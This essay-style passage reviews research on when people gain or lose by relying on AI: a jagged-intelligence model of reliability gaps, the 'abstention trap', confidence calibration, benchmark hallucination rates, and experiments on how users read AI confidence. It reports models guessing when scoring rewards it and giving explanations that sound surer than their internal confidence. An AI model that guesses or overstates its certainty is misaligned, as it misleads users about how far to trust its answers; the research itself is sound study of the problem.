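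They also compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In the 171 comparisons where this was possible, the combination did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. A person can fall short of this standard and still benefit from the AI. If she is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with the AI, and the AI alone would be right 90% of the time, she has gained 10 percentage points and missed another 10. It appears to be normal for users to miss some of the possible benefit, and less common for them to do worse than they would without AI.

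How much less common can be estimated roughly from how widely the results varied. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 93% of the variation in the gains to real differences between comparisons instead of chance. If a typical comparison had n people in each group, chance alone would contribute a variance of about 2/n, so the variance of the true effects would be about

(2/n) × 0.93/0.07.

If the true effects also follow a bell curve around 0.53, AI made the average participant worse off in about 23% of comparisons when n is 50, and in about 15% when n is 100. These figures are only a guide, because they depend on the assumed group size and on counting gains in speed, accuracy and creativity as equivalent. They also cover only tasks that researchers chose, in peer-reviewed papers that often tested older models.

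Losses may become rarer as models improve. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people much more when it was better than they were at the task. The trials described here that found losses used models from 2023 to early 2025. But the overall pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis closely resembled that in their earlier one, which mostly covered AI systems from before ChatGPT. Overall, people working with AI still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

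Some users can also lose in a trial where the average user does not. In the Kenya trial, the overall effect was close to zero, but half the owners belonged to a group that did worse. Counting only the trials in which the average user lost would leave these owners out.

Comparisons between AI and no AI also miss people who use AI for too few tasks. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Mapping AI into Production* studied 515 fast-growing startups, all of which received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. Firms that also learned how others had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. Even with the tools and training, companies had overlooked many places where AI might help.

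Most trials are also too short to show whether people lose skills. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no reliable effect on how much programming students learned, but its margin of error allows for a modest loss or a larger gain.

None of these figures shows how often people lose by using AI in everyday life, which depends on what they ask and what they would have done otherwise. The Kenyan trial comes closest, because the owners could ask any business question and the researchers tracked their income. But the owners asked a 2023 model for advice on decisions where the right answer depended on details of their business, and such advice is harder to get right than much of what people ask an AI to do.

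## How much experience it would take to map the limits

More practice with AI did not clearly help the Kenyan business owners or the programmers in METR's first trial. Whether that is surprising depends on how much practice a person needs to learn an AI's limits. Gans's model of jagged intelligence offers a way to think about this by treating those limits as a map the user cannot see.

### A line of tasks with gaps in it

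In the model, each task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together, and its correct answer is a number. The AI has the exact answer at some scattered points. Between them, the correct answer varies randomly, following Brownian motion. The difference between the answers to two tasks a distance d apart has variance d (the average squared difference), so even very similar tasks can have different answers.

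When a task x lies between two known points a and b, the AI draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its estimate. No other estimate would do better on average, and its expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error across the gap is a sixth of the gap's length.

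For the bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, these formulas give an average error of 2/6 = 0.33 on a short span and 8/6 = 1.33 on a long one. As before, using the AI is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, so a user whose tolerance for error, q, is 1 can accept an average gap of up to 6 metres. The engineer's average of 5 metres implies an error of 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the walker's average of 6.8 metres implies an error of 1.13, so she loses 0.13 per task by relying on the AI for everything.

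She would gain if she could see the pylons. Using the AI only on the short spans is worth 0.13 per task, averaged over all her tasks. Also using it on the first and last 1.17 metres of each long span, where the error is still below 1, raises the value to 0.24, though she would then use the AI for only 43% of her tasks.

### The rule for a user who cannot see the gaps

The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres is an example of the inspection paradox. If buses arrive at alternating intervals of 2 and 8 minutes, a passenger who turns up at a random moment will usually arrive during an 8-minute interval. Similarly, a user whose tasks fall evenly along Gans's line meets long gaps more often than she would if every gap were equally likely, because longer gaps cover more of the line.

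Gans scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. The nearest known points to the left and right of a task are each 1/λ away on average, so the gap containing the task averages 2/λ, twice the overall average.

The same result follows from the distribution of gap lengths. Random scattering produces gaps of length x with density λe^(−λx). The chance of landing in a gap is proportional to its length, so the gaps that users land in have density λ²x·e^(−λx), with mean 2/λ.

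Since the average error is a sixth of the gap, a user meets an average error of 1/(3λ), and relying on the AI for everything is worth 1 − 1/(3λq). If she cannot see the gaps, she should adopt it only when

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

A benchmark with one question per gap would give an average error of 1/(6λ), half of what a user encounters. A manager using that benchmark would adopt the tool whenever q was above 1/(6λ), but staff would lose by relying on it if q was below 1/(3λ).

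The doubling comes from random scattering. For any other pattern, the average gap a user meets is the ordinary average times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The bridge's gaps have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the average gap a user meets is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. When the points are evenly spaced, CV is 0 and the two averages are equal.

Some benchmarks make AI look worse than it is in use. The impossible-premise questions from Wu and colleagues, for example, exaggerate the risk. Gans notes that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes on questions users submit, comes closer to sampling real use.

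### What greater density changes

Gans represents AI progress as a rise in λ, the density of points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. When the points are scattered randomly, CV stays at 1 at any density. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

However, the errors do get smaller, and users care more about this than about the ratio between long and short gaps. Both effects depend on one number, R = 3λq, the user's tolerance divided by the average error she encounters. Gans's formulas give the following values.

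| R | Value to a user who can't see the gaps | Value to one who can | Share of tasks the second user gives the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (she avoids the AI) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

Knowing where the AI is unreliable matters most when it is slightly too unreliable to use for everything. At R = 1, this knowledge makes a tool with no net value useful. By R = 4, the AI is good enough on 99% of tasks, and knowing which tasks are the exceptions adds almost nothing. The model therefore supports the optimists about better AI, provided that the tasks and stakes stay the same. If people respond to better AI by giving it tasks where errors do more harm, q falls as λ rises, and R may not change.

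Developers could also make the gaps more even. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the average gap the walker meets from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while splitting a 2-metre span the same way cuts it only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer trying to improve a score like the engineer's would have no reason to fix the worst gap first.

### Learning the map by checking answers

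Most users can't see the gaps, but they can check answers and remember where the AI did badly. Gans imagines a user who does this like a careful statistician. The user starts with an uncertain estimate of the size of the AI's error on each task. Each check gives her a noisy measurement of the error on one task, with noise variance σₙ². She also learns about other tasks, especially those she considers similar. Formally, her beliefs are a Gaussian process.

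Let m(t) be her greatest remaining uncertainty about any task after t checks, measured as a variance. Gans assumes that she learns in an efficient way, by always checking the task she is least sure about. Once m(t) has fallen to σₙ² or below, which happens at check t₀, he proves that

m(t) ≤ 4σₙ²·γ(t)/(t − t₀).

The quantity γ(t) is the information gain, the most that any set of t checks could tell her about the whole map.

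The proof adds up the information she gains from each check. Checking a task with uncertainty s² yields ½·ln(1 + s²/σₙ²) units of information, which is at least s²/(4σₙ²) when s² is no larger than σₙ². The total can't exceed γ(t), so the uncertainties of the tasks just before she checked them add up to at most 4σₙ²·γ(t). She always checked the task she was most uncertain about, and her greatest uncertainty never rises, so her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most the average of those values.

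If a few checks reveal most of the map, γ(t) levels off, and doubling the number of checks halves the upper limit on her uncertainty. If she learns little from each check beyond the task she checked, γ(t) grows almost as fast as t, and the limit hardly falls as she makes more checks.

Gans's theorem sets a maximum on how much uncertainty a user who tests the AI this way will have left, so it limits how slowly she can learn. He calls it "a speed limit on mastery", but to limit how fast she can learn, it would also have to set a minimum on her remaining uncertainty, and it doesn't.

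### Many features at once

Real tasks differ in more than one way, so Gans considers maps with d dimensions. A request for legal advice, for example, might vary in subject, country, length, wording and number of exceptions. For one common family of beliefs about similarity, γ(t) grows no faster than roughly t^(d/(2ν + d)), where ν measures how smoothly the AI's reliability changes from task to task. A user then needs about 2^(1 + d/(2ν)) times as many checks to halve the limit on her uncertainty.

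| Dimensions | Rough map (ν = 0.5) | Smooth map (ν = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 8 times | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 2,048 times | 8 times |
| 28 | 537 million times | 97 times |

The map's smoothness matters as much as its number of dimensions. With 28 dimensions, a user might still make progress if the map is smooth, but would have no useful guarantee if it is rough.

A simpler calculation shows what this could mean in days. Take the AI that is right on 95% of kind A and 40% of kind B, and suppose that the user checks five answers from each group of similar tasks. If she treats a group as kind A whenever at least four of the five are right, she will classify about 98% of kind A groups and 91% of kind B groups correctly. Now suppose that each feature of a task has three possible values and that she treats every combination as a separate group. At 20 checked answers a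 day, she would need:

- less than a day for one feature (3 groups and 15 checks)
- about two months for five features (243 groups and 1,215 checks)
- about 40 years for ten features (59,049 groups and 295,245 checks).

If she knew that only two of the ten features mattered, she would need just 45 checks. Most of the work is finding out which features to watch, and a novice has the least information about that.

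Gans expects people to learn an AI's limits quickly in a narrow job with standard templates and slowly with open-ended requests. He points out that a user can sometimes turn a task into a familiar one by rewording it, splitting it up or adding context. For example, she might not know whether an AI can assess a whole lease, but she may know that it reliably finds a named clause.

### The abstention trap

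The theorem assumes that the user tests the AI where she is least sure of it, but a cautious person uses it only where she already trusts it.

Suppose her tolerance q is 1 and she expects an error of 0.6 on some kind of task. On average, using the AI would be worth 0.4. But her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, and because mistakes are serious she adds two standard deviations to it. The result, 1.2, is above her tolerance, so she does the task herself. She then gets no feedback on the AI's error, and her uncertainty stays at 0.3. She will make the same choice next time, even if a new version of the AI has cut the true error to 0.1.

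Gans proves a strict version of the abstention trap for a user who learns only from tasks she gives the AI and who draws no conclusions about tasks beyond a certain distance from those she has tried. Even if the AI becomes nearly perfect at tasks outside that distance, the improvement won't change what she believes or does, or benefit her, unless she tries some of them.

Improvements on tasks closer to what she already does can lead her to try the task she has been avoiding. Suppose she tries a neighbouring task that she only just trusts the AI to do. She expects an error of 0.4, with the same standard deviation of 0.3, but finds an error of 0.1. If her checks also have a standard deviation of 0.3 and she believes that errors on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, her estimate for the avoided task falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Its standard deviation falls to about 0.25, and her cautious figure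 drops from 1.2 to 0.97. She will now try the avoided task, and success there may lead her to try tasks further from her usual work.

She could also get out of this trap more easily by giving the AI an old problem whose answer she knows, or by asking a colleague who uses it for such tasks. People are therefore most likely to stay in it if they have stopped using an AI and have no reason to look at it again.

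The model also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything, so her old rules stay safe, though they may become too cautious. Bansal and colleagues found that real updates can introduce new errors, so users have good reason to recheck the AI even on tasks where they have come to trust it.

### Where people's questions fall

The inspection paradox hurts users if their tasks are spread evenly along the line. On the bridge, if a share w of a user's tasks come from the short spans, the average gap she meets is 2w + 8(1 − w) metres. If w is at least a third, that average is no more than the 6 metres she can accept. If w is above a half, the engineer's figure overstates her average gap.

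*Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later working paper by Gans (2026), drops the assumption of an even spread. Without that assumption, an organisation does worse than a benchmark predicts exactly when the tasks it most often uses AI for are those the AI handles worst. Gans recommends that AI companies publish results by category, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of work.

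People's questions do cluster. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in February, divided between its consumer assistant, Claude.ai, and its service for developers. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of the Claude.ai conversations, and computing and mathematical work made up 35%. An AI can also easily practise coding with automatic marking, so many of these questions probably fall where the AI is strong.

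But the clustering had weakened since November, when the top ten tasks made up 24%. Personal conversations had grown from 35% to 42% of the total, partly because new users asked more casual questions. As AI spreads, evidence from early users may become a poorer guide to how well it serves everyone else.

A change in the mix of cases can make an AI seem much more or less reliable, even when the AI stays the same. The small networks that Tsiokos trained made most of their errors near the cutoffs between categories. About 46% of high boards are that close to a cutoff, compared with 2.5% of low ones. Someone who saw mostly high boards would therefore find the same system much less reliable than someone who saw mostly low ones.

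### Whether similar questions have similar results

Learning from experience also requires recognizing which tasks are alike. Some evidence comes from research on routers, which are programs that send each question to the AI model predicted to answer it best. Developers train routers on records of which models did well on which questions, so routers have the feedback that ordinary users lack.

One simple router finds the past questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. It compares questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that this method often matched or beat more complex ones. The questions varied in fewer ways than the length of these lists might suggest, with an effective dimension of about 2 to 28. The closer two questions were, the more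 similar the models' rankings on them. This supports Gans's assumption that nearby tasks have related results, although knowing which model is best on a question is different from knowing whether its answer will be right.

However, finding similar questions may do little more than identify the type of task. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), about 96% of a question's hundred nearest neighbours came from the same family of tasks in one collection, and 97% in another. Picking the model with the best average for the family worked nearly as well as comparing individual questions. A user can often recognise the family already, but she needs to know which questions within it are risky. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that routers of many designs had trouble predicting whether a model would get a particular question right. More elaborate training added little to the simple method,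 even on hard questions.

Broad subject areas are also a poor guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so a model that predicts one thing well from a set of records may predict another badly.

What a question demands is a better cue to whether an AI will answer it correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than embeddings did, especially on new kinds of task.

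It also suggests that the real limits may be easier to map than the ones Gans describes, because his user has no reason to expect errors to rise in any particular direction. If success falls as each demand increases, a user can look for the level on each scale at which the AI starts to fail, without testing every combination. But an automated system produced the ratings, and a layperson may be unable to judge how much specialist knowledge a question demands, because judging that can require the knowledge she lacks.

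### Missing feedback and failures of another kind

Gans allows for noisy checks, which slow the user's learning but don't mislead her on average. A user who misses many of the AI's mistakes is misled because she counts them as successes, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to her.

The model may also be wrong about where errors occur. In the model, an AI is most reliable near cases it has learned and least reliable far from them. But Bhatia's network handled nearly solved boards well at the end of a game and failed on them at the start of one, and extra training near the cutoffs did not reliably help Tsiokos's networks. These networks are tiny, but the results show that a system can fail right next to cases it has mastered, for reasons other than a gap in coverage.

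### Which predictions researchers have tested

Gans's paper is entirely theoretical and does not estimate λ, the spread of the gaps, or the learning rate for any real AI. His figures show how these quantities are related, but a user can't work out from them how many checks she needs. Some experiments are relevant to parts of the model. Lessons about where an image system failed raised people's accuracy, which fits the idea that seeing the gaps is valuable. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an AI's errors better when cases have few features. Neither experiment measured how fast uncertainty falls or compared that rate with the theorem.

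Anthropic's data provide a rough check on whether experience helps outside the laboratory. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further adjustment for the model, language, country and type of use. Experienced users may therefore do better partly because they choose more suitable tasks, but most of their advantage seems to come from something else, such as better prompts.

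Differences between the people may also explain it. Early users are often technical specialists, and those who got poor results may have left. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a conversation with an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed would have counted as a success.

In the same data, long-standing users had a slightly wider range of tasks than newer ones. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of their use, compared with 22.2% for newer users. This is weak evidence against the abstention trap, because if experience taught people to retreat to a few safe tasks, long-standing users should have the narrower range. But the sample excludes anyone who tried Claude, saw it fail and gave up, and those are the people the trap is about.

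## Whether the AI can tell users where its limits are

An AI could help users decide when to rely on it by stating its confidence in each answer, or by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Users would then not have to learn its limits slowly from their own successes and failures. But this works only if these signals track whether the answers are correct and users interpret them properly.

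### One AI with five ways of stating its confidence

Suppose a novice asks equal numbers of kind A and kind B questions to the AI that is right on 95% of kind A and 40% of kind B. Her friend is right on 70% of both kinds. She uses the AI's answer when its stated confidence is above 70%, and otherwise asks her friend. The table shows how she does with five versions of the AI, which give identical answers but state different confidence levels.

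| Version | Confidence on kind A | Confidence on kind B | When she uses the AI | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on each kind | 95% | 40% | Kind A only | 82.5% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 85% | Always | 67.5% |
| Underconfident | 65% | 20% | Never | 70% |
| Reversed | 40% | 95% | Kind B only | 55% |
| Same for everything | 67.5% | 67.5% | Never | 70% |

With the first version, she picks the better source every time without knowing anything about the subject. The overconfident version leads her to accept kind B answers, most of which are wrong, and she would do better without it.

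The last version is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 67.5% of the time and gives exactly that figure, but it doesn't help her. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a system that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both systems lack discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

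The first three versions all have an AUC of 0.81 because they rank the two kinds of question in the same order. The reversed version has an AUC of 0.19, and the last has 0.5. If the novice learned what the numbers really meant, she could get 82.5% right with any of the first four versions, but she could learn nothing from the last.

### Models that took an economics exam

An AI that could recognise the problems it was likely to get wrong could warn users before they relied on it. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. Each problem had a plain version and a version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. The models attempted each version ten times, including five times with a request for a full explanation.

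The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and barely changed for the other. Models that reason before answering were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as the other models' did.

The wrong answers looked as good as the right ones. When Akimitsu asked the models for explanations, they gave one on 93% of the plain problems and 92% of the altered ones. Their final answer followed from the reasoning they showed in 86% of cases on the plain problems and 85% on the altered ones. A reader who checked only whether the reasoning supported the answer would have seen almost no sign that the extra passage had made the models less accurate.

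In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by each model's rating of the plain version.

| Model's difficulty rating | Right on the plain version | Right with the extra passage | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% | 18 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% | 14 |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% | 10 |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% | 6 |

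The ratings identified the hardest problems but were a poor guide to the rest. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If a user had set aside every problem in the top band, the models would have been right on about 65% of the remaining plain problems, compared with 60% of all plain problems.

The extra passage did the most damage on problems that the models had rated easy, which are also the ones a person is least likely to check. This is partly because 42% of the cases in the band rated hardest were problems that a model never solved even in plain form, so the passage couldn't make the result any worse. The pattern weakens when Akimitsu leaves such cases out. The models also rated the altered problems slightly easier than the plain ones, by 0.18 points, but a gap that large would arise by chance in about 7% of experiments like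 this one.

A model's confidence in a finished answer could be a better guide than these difficulty ratings, because trouble with a problem might appear only once the model starts working on it.

### How often models guess

Abstention is the easiest warning to understand, since the user simply gets no answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess instead. If a test counts only right answers, a guess can raise a model's score and never lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the first version that such scoring gives models, and the companies that train them, a reason to attempt every question. Its own net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A guess with a chance p of being right then adds, on average,

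p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so guessing pays only when p is above one half.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 98% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other 2% would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

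Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the November rates as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly equals its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly. The published scores allow this calculation for three models.

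| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Chance that a full answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. If it got 68% of the questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, then its 59% rate means that it got about 19% of all questions wrong. All these shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions in October that had become too easy for the models.

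The last column of the table is the most useful to a novice, because she can see whether she got an answer but not whether it is right. A full answer from Gemini 4 Carbon deserves more trust than one from Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 gave more right answers in total. If she can find the answer elsewhere more than about a third of the time when a model doesn't give her a full one, she will end up with more right answers by using Carbon.

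Some recent models guess much less often than their predecessors. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. That 51% isn't strictly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the questions changed in between. Comparing figures from different organisations is even riskier. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%.

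### What it costs to abstain

A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors but also withholds some right answers. How many right answers it withholds depends on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured here by AUC. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, so out of 100 questions it answered only 36 correctly instead of 75. With an AUC of 0.85, it would have withheld about 28%. The loss became negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95.

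In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never separate all their true answers from their false ones. They also suspect that most progress on factual accuracy has come from models knowing more, with little improvement in recognising what they don't know.

GPT-6 Astra looks like a counterexample, since it guessed much less often without becoming less accurate. But it may also have stored more facts than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have made up for the right answers it lost by abstaining. Other researchers are more hopeful because they think that models contain a representation of what is true and that better methods could read it. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers the many obscure facts on which models tend to fail.

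A model with access to a search engine still has to decide when to search, and what to accept when a web page contradicts what it learned in training. Yona and colleagues argue that it needs a good sense of its own uncertainty for both decisions.

One proposal is for models to hedge instead of either answering confidently or not answering. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of ten answers, so about six are right. If it abstains on all ten, the user loses those six, but if it gives all ten with a warning, the user gets the six and knows to check.

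A model's hedging should reflect how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. Yona and colleagues think this is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state, so the model doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. But a model that keeps making the same mistake would sound sure of it, and they accept that only more knowledge can correct such errors.

Akimitsu's results suggest that these errors could be common. The extra passage made answers much less accurate, but on average the models changed their answers between attempts about as often as before. Models with no separate reasoning stage tended to give the same answer slightly more often. Hedges based on how consistently a model answers might therefore have missed much of the loss of accuracy. However, Akimitsu ran the models on a setting that keeps random variation low, and their answers might have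 varied more on an ordinary setting.

### What people infer from the wording

People who use a chat assistant normally see only its words, which may not convey whatever signal the model has about whether its answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that signal is lost. The study used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

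In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates were generally too high and little better than guessing at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

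A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in answers whose explanations sounded more sure, so they understood the hedges. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

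Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could therefore make an AI's limits more visible just by changing how it words its answers, at least for models like these.

Participants became better at judging the AI's answers, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer, they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could now recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to give a better one. The novice in the earlier example benefited from an honest signal only because she had a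 friend to ask.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also commit to an answer and then produce whatever text best supports it. If the first reason is right, developers who want honest hedging may have to accept answers that users like less. Yona and colleagues respond that a hedge can be small, such as a note beside one doubtful date or line of code.

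### Learning to read a misleading score

If an AI misstates its confidence in a consistent way, users might learn to correct for it, as they would for a clock that runs ten minutes fast. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help.

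The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of score. The table shows the midpoint of the score range for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
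| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with standard ones. Most of the gains came within a session that typically lasted nine minutes.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which someone turns the AI's stated confidence c into her own estimate v of its chance of being right:

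ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w·ln(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is her general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight she gives its stated confidence. After each round, she compares v with the result and adjusts both numbers. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI stated 60% confidence, a typical participant would have given it about a 70% chance of being right at the start and about 32% at the end. The true figure was about 1%, so her estimate had become much more accurate but was still too high.

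People had much more trouble with reversed scores. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed had mostly stopped paying attention to the score, since their estimated w had fallen to about zero. Ignoring the score was better than trusting high scores, but it left useful information unused.

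The experiment made learning easier than it would be with a real assistant, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their AUC was about 0.998, compared with the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models. Someone who read the experiment's scores perfectly would have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. With an AUC of 0.75, that figure would be only about 68%, assuming that scores follow bell curves and half the answers are right.

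The participants also received feedback after every judgement, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. Users cannot tell from a confidence score alone that it is too high, so they need to know whether the answers were correct before they can adjust for the bias. The bias also stayed the same for all 50 rounds. If an assistant is overconfident about tax law and underconfident about cookery, a user would have to learn a separate correction for each.
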